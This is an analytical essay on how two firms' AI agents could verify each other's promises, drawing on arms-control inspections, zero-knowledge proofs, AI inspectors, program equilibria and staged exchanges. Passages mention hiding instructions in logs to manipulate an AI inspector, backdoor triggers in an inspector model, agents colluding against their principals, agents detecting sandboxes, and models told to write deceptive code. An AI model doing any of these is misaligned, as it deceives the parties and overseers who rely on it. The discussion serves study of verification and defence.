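An older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found no evidence for this and plenty against it. Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so Washington was right that Iraq was tempted to rearm, though wrong that it still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman's claim that full access would have prevented the war assumes that American leaders would have accepted a finding that Iraq had none.

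Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build battleships, usually in the open, so Britain's Admiralty thought inspections were "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Intrusive inspections had worked in defeated Germany, and France wanted them in any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

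During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that satellites could count. They failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The two sides disagreed over even small numbers of inspections. In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year to check for underground nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

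Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles come closest to a controlled comparison, because the weapons stayed much the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. By 1987 the negotiators had settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The narrower inspections weren't the only reason for the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also changed and had come to think its generals exaggerated the danger of inspections.

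The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure is not an estimate of what better inspection methods could have saved.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to look more closely when an outsider can't easily tell military from civilian use, and they see more beyond what they came to check when armies and industry use the technology widely. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets.

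Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies this way. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

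Talks on anti-satellite weapons ran into both problems in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check.

B's computers belong in the same category as the satellites, because permitted and forbidden uses of the data look alike and the same machine may also handle the rest of B's business. B can reduce the second problem by putting A's data on a dedicated server. An inspector would then see few unrelated secrets, much as an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks. But permitted uses would be just as hard to tell from forbidden ones.

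### Showing inspectors less

States have also let inspectors in while controlling what they see, a practice known as managed access. New START, for example, allowed covers over reentry vehicles. Under a 1991 START inspection annex published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could measure certain items only at points their escort chose. Hosts also worried about the inspectors' equipment. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors had to give the host a sample of each radiation detector to examine or buy before its first use.

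Under the 1987 INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s in sealed canisters. This worked because the measurements only had to show whether a missile carried three warheads or one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings from both missiles at Soviet bases in 1989. Later teams measured neutrons outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. If the readings differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings showed.

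A margin of 50% was enough to tell one warhead from three, though it would be useless for studying a warhead's design. *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that this measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear components. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

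A future treaty might limit warheads in storage. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead, which takes much more revealing measurements. One answer is an information barrier, a device that makes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why these devices are hard to accept in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it, since it usually stays with the host between visits.

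A simple test also gives less assurance. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would check for plutonium, a minimum mass and a suitable mix of isotopes. A host that knows those thresholds can tell exactly which fakes will pass.

### Comparing warheads without looking at them

Glaser and colleagues proposed to avoid recording the secret. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They explain it with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that the bags hold equal numbers without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs and leaves the tenth uncounted. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of that pair, and Bob counts the totals.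 If both buckets contain 653 marbles, the bags almost certainly match, but Bob can't tell whether each bag held 40 or 140.

For warheads, the marbles become neutrons. The physicists' first design started pairs of detectors at random values. Their later one, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses preloads that cancel out the image of a genuine warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the steps:

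1. Both sides accept one warhead as the genuine reference, for example one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile. They also agree on the count that each detector would record with nothing in front of it, say 1,200.
2. In private, the host preloads sets of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 700 counts through to a particular detector, the host preloads that detector with 500.
3. The inspector chooses an angle and a neutron energy, then decides at random which preloaded set goes behind which warhead.
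4. The host exposes the warheads to neutrons. Behind a genuine one, every detector should end up at about 1,200.
5. The inspector reads all the detectors and retests some of them to confirm that they work.

A genuine warhead produces a flat image, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. The detectors contain a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with or bug.

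A host that wants to pass off a fake must prepare a preload to match it and hope that the inspector pairs the two. With one reference and one fake, the chance is one in two. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

With ten objects, the host does best by faking all nine that aren't the reference. The one genuine preload then has a 1 in 10 chance of being placed behind the reference, which would hide the fakes. If the test also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 per round.

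Philippe and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, arranged under a cover. The matching pattern gave a flat image. Three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly, but the fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was borderline and would need more testing. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would work on warheads.

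A panel at Sandia National Laboratories was sceptical about the step from cryptography to hardware. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the test shows only that the objects are alike. They could all be empty containers unless the reference is genuine, and the panel thought this would have to be proved by other means.

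A failed test also reveals part of the preload, and with it part of the design. This might deter a cheat, but an honest host could give away secrets by placing a warhead slightly off-centre. Repeating a digital proof takes very little time, while each warhead measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best protocol as not yet fully worked out.

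### What B would be giving away

Besides its reservation price (the most it would pay for the data), B may have to protect other clients' data that it has promised to keep private. Its most valuable secret may be the weights of its fraud model, because anyone who has them can run a copy.

Coe and Vaynman's model understates this danger in one respect. In it, a host can expel the inspectors and return to its earlier conflict payoffs, but B can't make A forget a price or give back a model.

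Daley warns that the danger also grows as analysis improves, because harmless-looking records may reveal much more when someone combines them with other data or studies them with a later AI system. This can start a cycle in which the inspected party hands over less and the inspector, left with more doubt, asks for more access, which is riskier to grant. Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability, under which the evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspector collected and kept.

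Selective disclosure is the simplest way to prove compliance without giving too much away. B's agent splits each log entry into fields, such as the time, the program, the purpose and the client. It adds a random value to each field, hashes the result and sends A only the hashes. If A later asks which program opened a record, B reveals that field and its random value, and A checks that they produce the hash it already has. The random value stops A from guessing a hidden field by hashing every likely answer.

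A similar method could work for prices. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, notes that a protocol could compute how far an offer exceeds a buyer's limit without revealing the limit, provided the buyer committed to it beforehand. But if A sees the exact excess, it can subtract that from its offer to get the limit. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the limit if A can keep asking. If A knows that B's limit is between 0 and 16, six well-chosen questions will narrow it to a range of 0.25. B therefore has to restrict how many questions A can ask, as well as what each answer reveals.

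Proof that an agent followed its rule may not secure a deal either. In one of Xie's examples of conflicting rules, the seller and buyer accept the same split of the value but estimate that value differently. Say seller A promises to leave buyer B 30% of the data's value. A values the data at 10, so it asks for 7. B also wants 30% but values the data at 8, so it won't pay more than 5.60. B would refuse A's price even if A proved that it had applied its rule honestly, so evidence for A's estimate would be more useful.

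### Proofs about computations

B could go further and prove what a program did without showing A the program or the data. B first publishes hashes of both, which commit it to that program and data. It then produces a mathematical proof that the hashed program, run on the hashed data, gave a particular output, and A checks the proof. In principle, B could show that its fraud model produced a given set of scores while keeping the weights secret.

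Cryptographers have built such proofs for neural networks, including large language models, and for audits of private training data. The proofs still require a lot of computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. B could do that for an occasional spot check but not for every step of a busy agent.

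Some checks depend on outside answers, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can make every check of this kind zero-knowledge, even if the verifier has far more time than the original computation took, so faster computers won't remove this limit. In their example, a company claims to have a molecule that passes certain tests, but the verifier can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without submitting its structure, which is the secret. The theorem rules out only a general method, so zero-knowledge versions of particular checks may still be possible.

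A has this problem if the contract leaves an expert to judge what counts as "fraud detection". To confirm that the expert approved B's queries, A would have to see the queries itself in order to show them to the expert.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the limit. If the expert or laboratory signs each answer, B can prove that it holds validly signed answers without revealing them. A then has to trust the signer to be honest and to guard the signing key, and B has to let the signer see the queries.

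### An inspector that forgets

A human inspector can't choose to forget a secret. The Sandia panel treated showing an inspector a result as equivalent to handing it over. Unlike any inspector states have had, an AI inspector could read everything, report whether B complied, and then cease to exist.

In one possible arrangement, A and B agree on a model, its instructions and the two verdicts it may give, "complied" or "violated". They load the model onto a sealed machine in B's building, and remote attestation confirms to both that it is the version they agreed on. B supplies logs that match the hashes it sent A earlier. The model reads the logs and gives its verdict, which B sees before it leaves the building. B then wipes the machine or destroys its disk. Because the machine is in B's building, B can make sure its own secrets are erased, whereas A could never make sure the customer file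 was.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties in this way, but only if the technology develops favourably. The main advantage of such an inspector is that it could handle questions too vague for a mathematical proof, such as whether a program's purpose was really to detect fraud. It would also take fairly little compute to run, as the full audit described earlier used about 48,000 tokens per run.

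The inspector's verdict could still be wrong. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two small OpenAI models judged dossiers of evidence about computer networks. The researchers had planted one visible defect in each of 24 dossiers, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output. Both models accepted all 24. A simple rule-based checker rejected them all, though the researchers had written its rules for those defects. Larger models might do better, but A should test any proposed inspector on doctored logs before relying on it.

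B could also try to manipulate the inspector by hiding instructions in the logs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists this kind of manipulation among the difficulties of AI code review, along with sabotage by the reviewing model and making sure that the review happens every time. Or B could leave out the incriminating files. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an automated inspector will pass a violator if it never receives the relevant facts.

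B also has reasons for suspicion, since even a one-word verdict can reveal something B wants to keep private. If A had trained the inspector, A could have taught it to answer "violated" whenever B's files showed a reservation price above 7. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by examining a model's weights, so A and B would do better to choose a model that neither of them built and neither can alter. A bare verdict also gives B no reasoning to dispute, but any explanation might reveal the information that the erasure was meant to protect.

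### Where the trust goes

A zero-knowledge proof nearly removes the trade-off between inspection and secrecy when the claim is about a computation on data that B has already fixed. A learns whether the claim is true and almost nothing else, and neither side has to trust the other's hardware. But most of what A wants to know is of a different kind, such as whether the data was genuine, whether an expert really gave an answer, or whether a sealed machine ran the right model. The tools for proving these things replace trust in A's discretion with trust in a signer, a chip manufacturer or a model developer.

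That can be a good exchange, because A has an obvious use for B's reservation price, while a chip manufacturer probably doesn't care about it. But a flaw in a widely used chip would expose everyone who relies on it, and TEE.fail showed that such flaws exist. Rival states have found this kind of trust hard to accept, which is why Philippe and colleagues used detectors without electronics. Two firms with a modest contract have less to lose and may accept commercial hardware.

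If the customer data in this deal stays on A's server, A itself can sign every record it releases, and B can then prove that its declared fraud program used genuine records. A would trust its own signature, and B would reveal only which records it asked for. But B still couldn't prove that no other program had also read the records.

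## Reading the other agent's program

A zero-knowledge proof can show A what B's program did with the data, but A also wants to know what B's agent will do next. States could never check this about a rival, because no inspector could examine how its leaders made decisions. But an AI agent's decisions come from software, which B could give to A.

### A program that trusts only its copies

Suppose A and B each write a short program to carry out their deal. The programs run once, at the same time, and each receives the other's source code before it acts. A's program cooperates by sending the real data, and B's cooperates by paying. As before, each firm gains 3 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a firm that cheats a cooperating partner gains more than 3.

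Both firms could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. Two copies cooperate, so each firm gains 3. If B submits anything else, A's program sends the useless file, which leaves B with 0 at best. A has no reason to switch either. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that can read one another's code. He proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

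Mutual cheating is still stable too. If A's program cheats no matter what it reads, B can do no better than cheat in return.

The copy-checking program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it will cheat a program that differs from it only by an added comment. Two firms with different programmers would almost never submit identical text. They could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but then someone would have to vet every new version in advance.

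### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that cheats it.

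Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first, and each cheats if it fails to find one.

The notation □*p* means "*p* has a proof". By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove □*p* → *p* ("if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true") can also prove *p*. Here *a* means "A's FairBot cooperates" and *b* means "B's FairBot cooperates".

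1. A's code makes A's program cooperate if there is a proof that B's will, so □*b* → *a*.
2. B's code does the same in reverse, so □*a* → *b*.
3. Anyone with a proof of "*a* and *b*" can get a proof of each part, so □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*).
4. Combining these gives □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "*a* and *b*".
6. Each program's search finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

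The proof needs only facts that anyone can establish by reading the two programs, so the FairBots can have different authors and even be written in different programming languages.

FairBot cheats by default, but at least among programs of this kind, cooperating by default makes cooperation harder. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat. Two copies of this program cheat each other, because the same argument now produces a proof of cheating. When it meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, the FairBot cheats and the trusting program cooperates.

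A usable FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it looks for, or it might search forever. Two limited FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem, according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the cooperation result in about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Running the searches would be impractical, so they worked out mathematically what the programs would do. For the same reason, A and B couldn't use FairBots for a real contract.

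### Cooperation by simulation

A could instead run B's program and see what it does, but if B's program also begins by running A's, neither finishes. In a fix from 2019, each program cooperates without running the other a small share of the time, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. Two such programs go through 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without running the other. Every program waiting on that result then cooperates too. If B submits a program that always cheats, it gets the data free 5% of the time, for an average gain of 0.4 instead of 3.

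This also works when nobody understands the other program's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the approach to groups of three or more, where the simulations could otherwise multiply without end. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but without one they cannot sustain some of those outcomes.

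In practice, A might have to pay to simulate B's agent and have no agent that B can simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. An honest AI would earn $50,000 for Alice and the company to split, but the company could have it steal all $150,000, and Alice declines because she expects this.

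If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox, the game has another equilibrium. She simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, while the company chooses theft 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. As in the inspection game, a cheaper check wouldn't make Alice check more often. If simulation cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but the company would choose theft only 1% of the time.

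Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two partners could each earn 100 from a startup, and one of them protects the money with a password. A wrong guess would land the other partner in jail, so the money is normally safe. But a partner who could easily simulate the password's owner would learn the password and steal the money. The owner foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns anything.

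The party that runs the simulation can also lose, because the other side can use it to make a threat believable. Suppose B programs its agent to walk away from any price above 3. If B only says so, A can dismiss the threat and hold out for 5. If A runs the agent and sees that the threat is real, A's best response is to accept 3, which leaves it a gain of 1 instead of 3. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar game in which free simulation cuts the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other player's from 1 to 2.

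Their model also assumes that a simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so A might learn only how likely the other agent is to cheat. Kovařík and Conitzer (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that simulation may then be useless. In the savings example, Alice breaks even if the chance of theft is 20%. The company could set the chance just below that, and Alice would get almost nothing for her $7,000. She may do better if she can choose how much money to entrust.

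### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that A can read or run B's program, that the same program later makes the decision, and that nobody can override it. The theorems treat a program's output as the player's action, but at firm B it may be only a recommendation. B could also give A fake code or change the code afterwards. Remote attestation would help with that, but it wouldn't stop an employee of B from cancelling a payment the agent had approved, or a second agent with different instructions from using the same bank account.

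Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when players see only part of each other's programs. If neither player randomises, and each can always swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both players cheat, however much irrelevant code they can see.

They then tested levels of transparency in between, using a library of eight programs. Each program had the full library but only a partial clue about which member it faced. The researchers measured transparency as the share of this uncertainty that the clue removed. In one set of tests, programs cooperated only if, given the clue, there was at least an 80% chance that the other program deserved it. Every equilibrium was mutual cheating at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable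 and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. A faces a harder problem than these programs did, because B can submit a program that A has never seen.

### Why neural networks are hard to inspect

Most of the behaviour of B's agent comes from a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network's parameters as incomprehensible to other agents. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially short ones written to be easy to check. Nobody designs a language model's weights that way, and B would want to keep them secret anyway. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that this kind of mutual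 transparency had yet to find practical applications.

Two networks could respond to each other's parameters without understanding them. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, reduce each agent to a single number. An agent's chance of cooperating rises with its own number and, more or less strongly, with the other agent's. The strength of this second effect is γ. If both agents start out undecided and adjust their own numbers selfishly, they move towards cooperation when

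γ > (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

Here *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *P* when both cheat, *T* for cheating a cooperator and *S* for being cheated. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1, γ has to exceed 1/3. Above that level, an agent that becomes more cooperative gains more from the other's response than it gives up. But the researchers built that response into the agents, and a neural network that had to learn it from scratch often failed. The model also gives each agent full access to the other's parameters.

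Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might eventually let A inspect the weights. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts or steps in its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Interpretability wasn't solely responsible, because the successful teams also used the training data and the model's behaviour. Still, the exercise shows that inspectors with enough access can sometimes discover what a model is trying to do.

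Certifying that a model has no hidden goal, or that it will pay B's last instalment, is much harder. Levine wrote in September 2026 that even a model's own engineers can often follow its thinking only by reading its chain of thought. When AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face that July, the investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes such transcripts less complete. By late 2026, interpretability could give A grounds for suspicion or some reassurance, but nothing close to the proof that a FairBot needs.

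### Language models as readers of strategies

If A can't read B's agent, that agent could write a program that A can read and let the program make the decisions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. They also scrambled every name in the code to keep the models from guessing based on descriptive names.

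| Model | Correct, original code | Correct, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the models mostly followed the logic of the code. They made more mistakes on strategies that involved randomness. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But the strategies came from a public library, and their authors weren't trying to fool a reader. Ten rounds also wouldn't reveal a program that starts cheating in the eleventh.

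In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each of ten matches, they saw the opponent's latest code and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code that GPT-4o judged to be intended mainly to mislead, and doing so didn't earn them substantially more than their opponents. Most programs analysed the opponent's code in the first match, but later ones relied more on how the opponent had played.

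The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers always won. Readable code made cooperation possible in these games but didn't guarantee it.

Strategies can also be written in plain language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine this way and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each one to every other and to itself. In each of the 81 pairings, the model read both strategies and decided whether one player would share a sum of money equally or take all of it. The top strategy shared only with those that would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5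 agreed with at least 96% of the original decisions, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on one model's reading.

When the winning strategy was paired with itself, its text allowed both sharing and taking, and all three models shared. FairBot's cooperation follows from a theorem, but here cooperation depended on how the models happened to resolve an ambiguity. Betrayal was also impossible in the experiment, because the model always applied the text as written. In practice, B could publish a good strategy and then let its agent ignore it.

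### Whether code reveals intentions

Arms inspectors counted missiles and measured neutrons because they could check what a state was able to do, but not what it meant to do. A government could publish its military doctrine, but its rivals could not know whether it would follow that doctrine in a crisis. Code can be better evidence of what an agent will do. For example, A can see from the scheduled job for deleting the customer file that the server will delete it on day 30 unless someone intervenes. So A should ask B to put as many of its promises as possible into short scripts rather than leave them to the language model's judgement.

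That only covers promises precise enough to write as a script. Keeping a promise like "use the data only to detect fraud" still depends on what B's agent and employees decide to do, and B may stage the program it shows A. This is in one respect easier than staging a fake missile, because B can swap one program for another in seconds and a satellite can't photograph the swap.

Levine warns that agents able to read each other could also collude against their principals (here, the firms) in ways that people can't detect. A's agent might learn from B's code that B's agent would return a favour, and accept a worse price for A to earn one. If the agents exchange code, each firm should keep a copy of everything its agent saw.

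Running B's agent in a sandbox avoids the need to understand its code, but it works only if the agent can't distinguish the sandbox from the actual deal. The simulated programs in the theorems cannot detect the simulation, but a language model might, for example because the customer names look invented or the bank never replies.

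## Exchanging commitments in stages

If A can't tell in advance what B's agent will do with the whole customer file, it can release a small part first and see how the agent handles it. States have often carried out large arms reductions in stages too. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2020) describes a common fear among critics that the United States will keep its side of these agreements while others don't. Stages limit how much a country can lose before it notices that others are cheating and stops, though they don't remove the risk.

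### Reductions with deadlines

The 1991 START treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to reduce their long-range nuclear forces in three phases. According to NTI's *START I*, the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and the deadlines for the three phases fell in 1997, 1999 and 2001.

| Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
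| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

The Soviet Union also promised to eliminate 22 launchers for its heavy SS-18 missile a year for seven years, according to PNND's *START I Treaty*.

Neither country's deadlines depended on whether the other had met the previous one. But each could follow the other's progress through inspections and exchanges of data, and some reductions didn't count until the other side had a chance to check them. Under the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, a heavy bomber converted to another role stayed in its old category until the other side inspected it or let a 20-day window pass.

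The 2002 Moscow Treaty did not divide its reductions into stages. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that the United States wanted to reduce at its own pace and to be able to put warheads back on its missiles later. A reduction reassures a rival less if it is easy to reverse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that took effect in 1997, required "essentially irreversible" destruction of chemical weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country had to test its first destruction plant within two years. It had to destroy 1% of its most dangerous category of weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. The annex gives several reasons for this order, including keeping every country's security undiminished during destruction, building confidence early and allowing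 time to gain experience.

Inspectors first counted the declared weapons and sealed the stores so that they would notice any removal. The host country had to warn them at least four hours before each shipment left for the destruction plant. The inspectors checked that the shipment arrived intact, watched the destruction in person and through instruments, and counted what remained at the end of each phase. The Convention's staff then confirmed how much the country had destroyed.

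A country that couldn't meet an intermediate deadline could ask for an extension, but it still had to reach the full cumulative percentage by the next deadline. The final deadline could move by up to five years. The United States and Russia both missed it, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to technical complications and environmental concerns. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Missing a stage's deadline is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, particularly when inspectors can see that the work is continuing.

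### A step-for-step deal that broke down

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States and North Korea linked the steps each would take. North Korea froze its graphite-moderated reactors, which were well suited to making plutonium for bombs. In return, an international consortium called KEDO would build it two light-water reactors, which were less suited to that purpose.

International inspectors monitored the freeze from the start. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, they would resume routine inspections of North Korea's other nuclear sites once the parties concluded the supply contract. When a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components, North Korea had to satisfy inspectors that it had declared all its nuclear material. This was the most demanding check, and David Albright, an American nuclear analyst,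 called it "a difficult step".

The plan made sense in principle, because KEDO would hold back the most valuable parts until North Korea had made its most sensitive disclosures. But the project ran years late. Although the target date for the reactors was 2003, KEDO signed the main construction contract only in December 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Major Breakthrough in Implementing US-North Korea Framework Agreement* (1999). By 2002 the two sides were also arguing about when the inspections should begin, and the phrase "significant portion" gave North Korea a reason to wait. American officials thought the inspections could take three to four years and wanted to start early to avoid delaying the project, according to NTI.

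That year, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called this "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and KEDO suspended construction in December 2003.

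The freeze had stopped plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea could undo it within months. The reactors promised in return would generate no electricity until they were finished, so North Korea had to wait until the end for most of what it was due. This gave it less to lose by breaking the agreement in the meantime.

### Why equal slices unravel

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to charity if the other does. Whoever gives first has to trust the other to match the full amount. If they take turns giving small sums, each risks only one small sum at a time and has a reason to continue, because stopping would end the other's contributions too.

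This reasoning has trouble with the last step. Suppose A and B each give up 100 in total and each get 150 from what the other does. They split the exchange into ten equal slices and move at the same time, and each stops for good if the other cheats. On each slice, each side gives up 10 and gets 15, a net gain of 5. Cheating on a slice saves 10 but forfeits the net gain of 5 on every later slice.

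| Slice | Saved by cheating | Forfeited later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A side gains by cheating on the last two slices. If both sides can see that those slices will fail, a side loses nothing by cheating on the eighth, so that slice fails too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier slice, back to the first, so the exchange never starts.

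Few real partners look that far ahead. In ContractSim, a supplier that expected GPT-5.6 Sol to miss the last payment would have demanded the money earlier or refused the contract.

### Shrinking slices, uncertain endings and bonds

One solution is to have no last slice. Suppose each slice is a fraction *r* of the size of the one before, for ever, and neither side minds waiting. After a slice that costs *x*, the slices still to come cost *x* × *r*/(1 − *r*) in total, and each side gains half of that amount from them. Cheating saves *x*, so both sides cooperate if

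½ × *r*/(1 − *r*) ≥ 1, which means *r* ≥ 2/3

The first slice is 1 − *r* of the whole, so it can be at most a third. With *r* = 2/3, the slices cost 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on. More generally, *r* must be at least the cost divided by the benefit, so a more profitable deal can start with a larger slice.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, found the same pattern for a seller who invests and a buyer who can keep the benefits without paying. In their model, no court can enforce payment, and the relationship may end by chance after any instalment. In one example with a 10% chance of breakdown after each instalment, the first instalment is 20% of the ideal investment. Because returns diminish, it yields 70% of the greatest possible gain, and five instalments together yield 91%.

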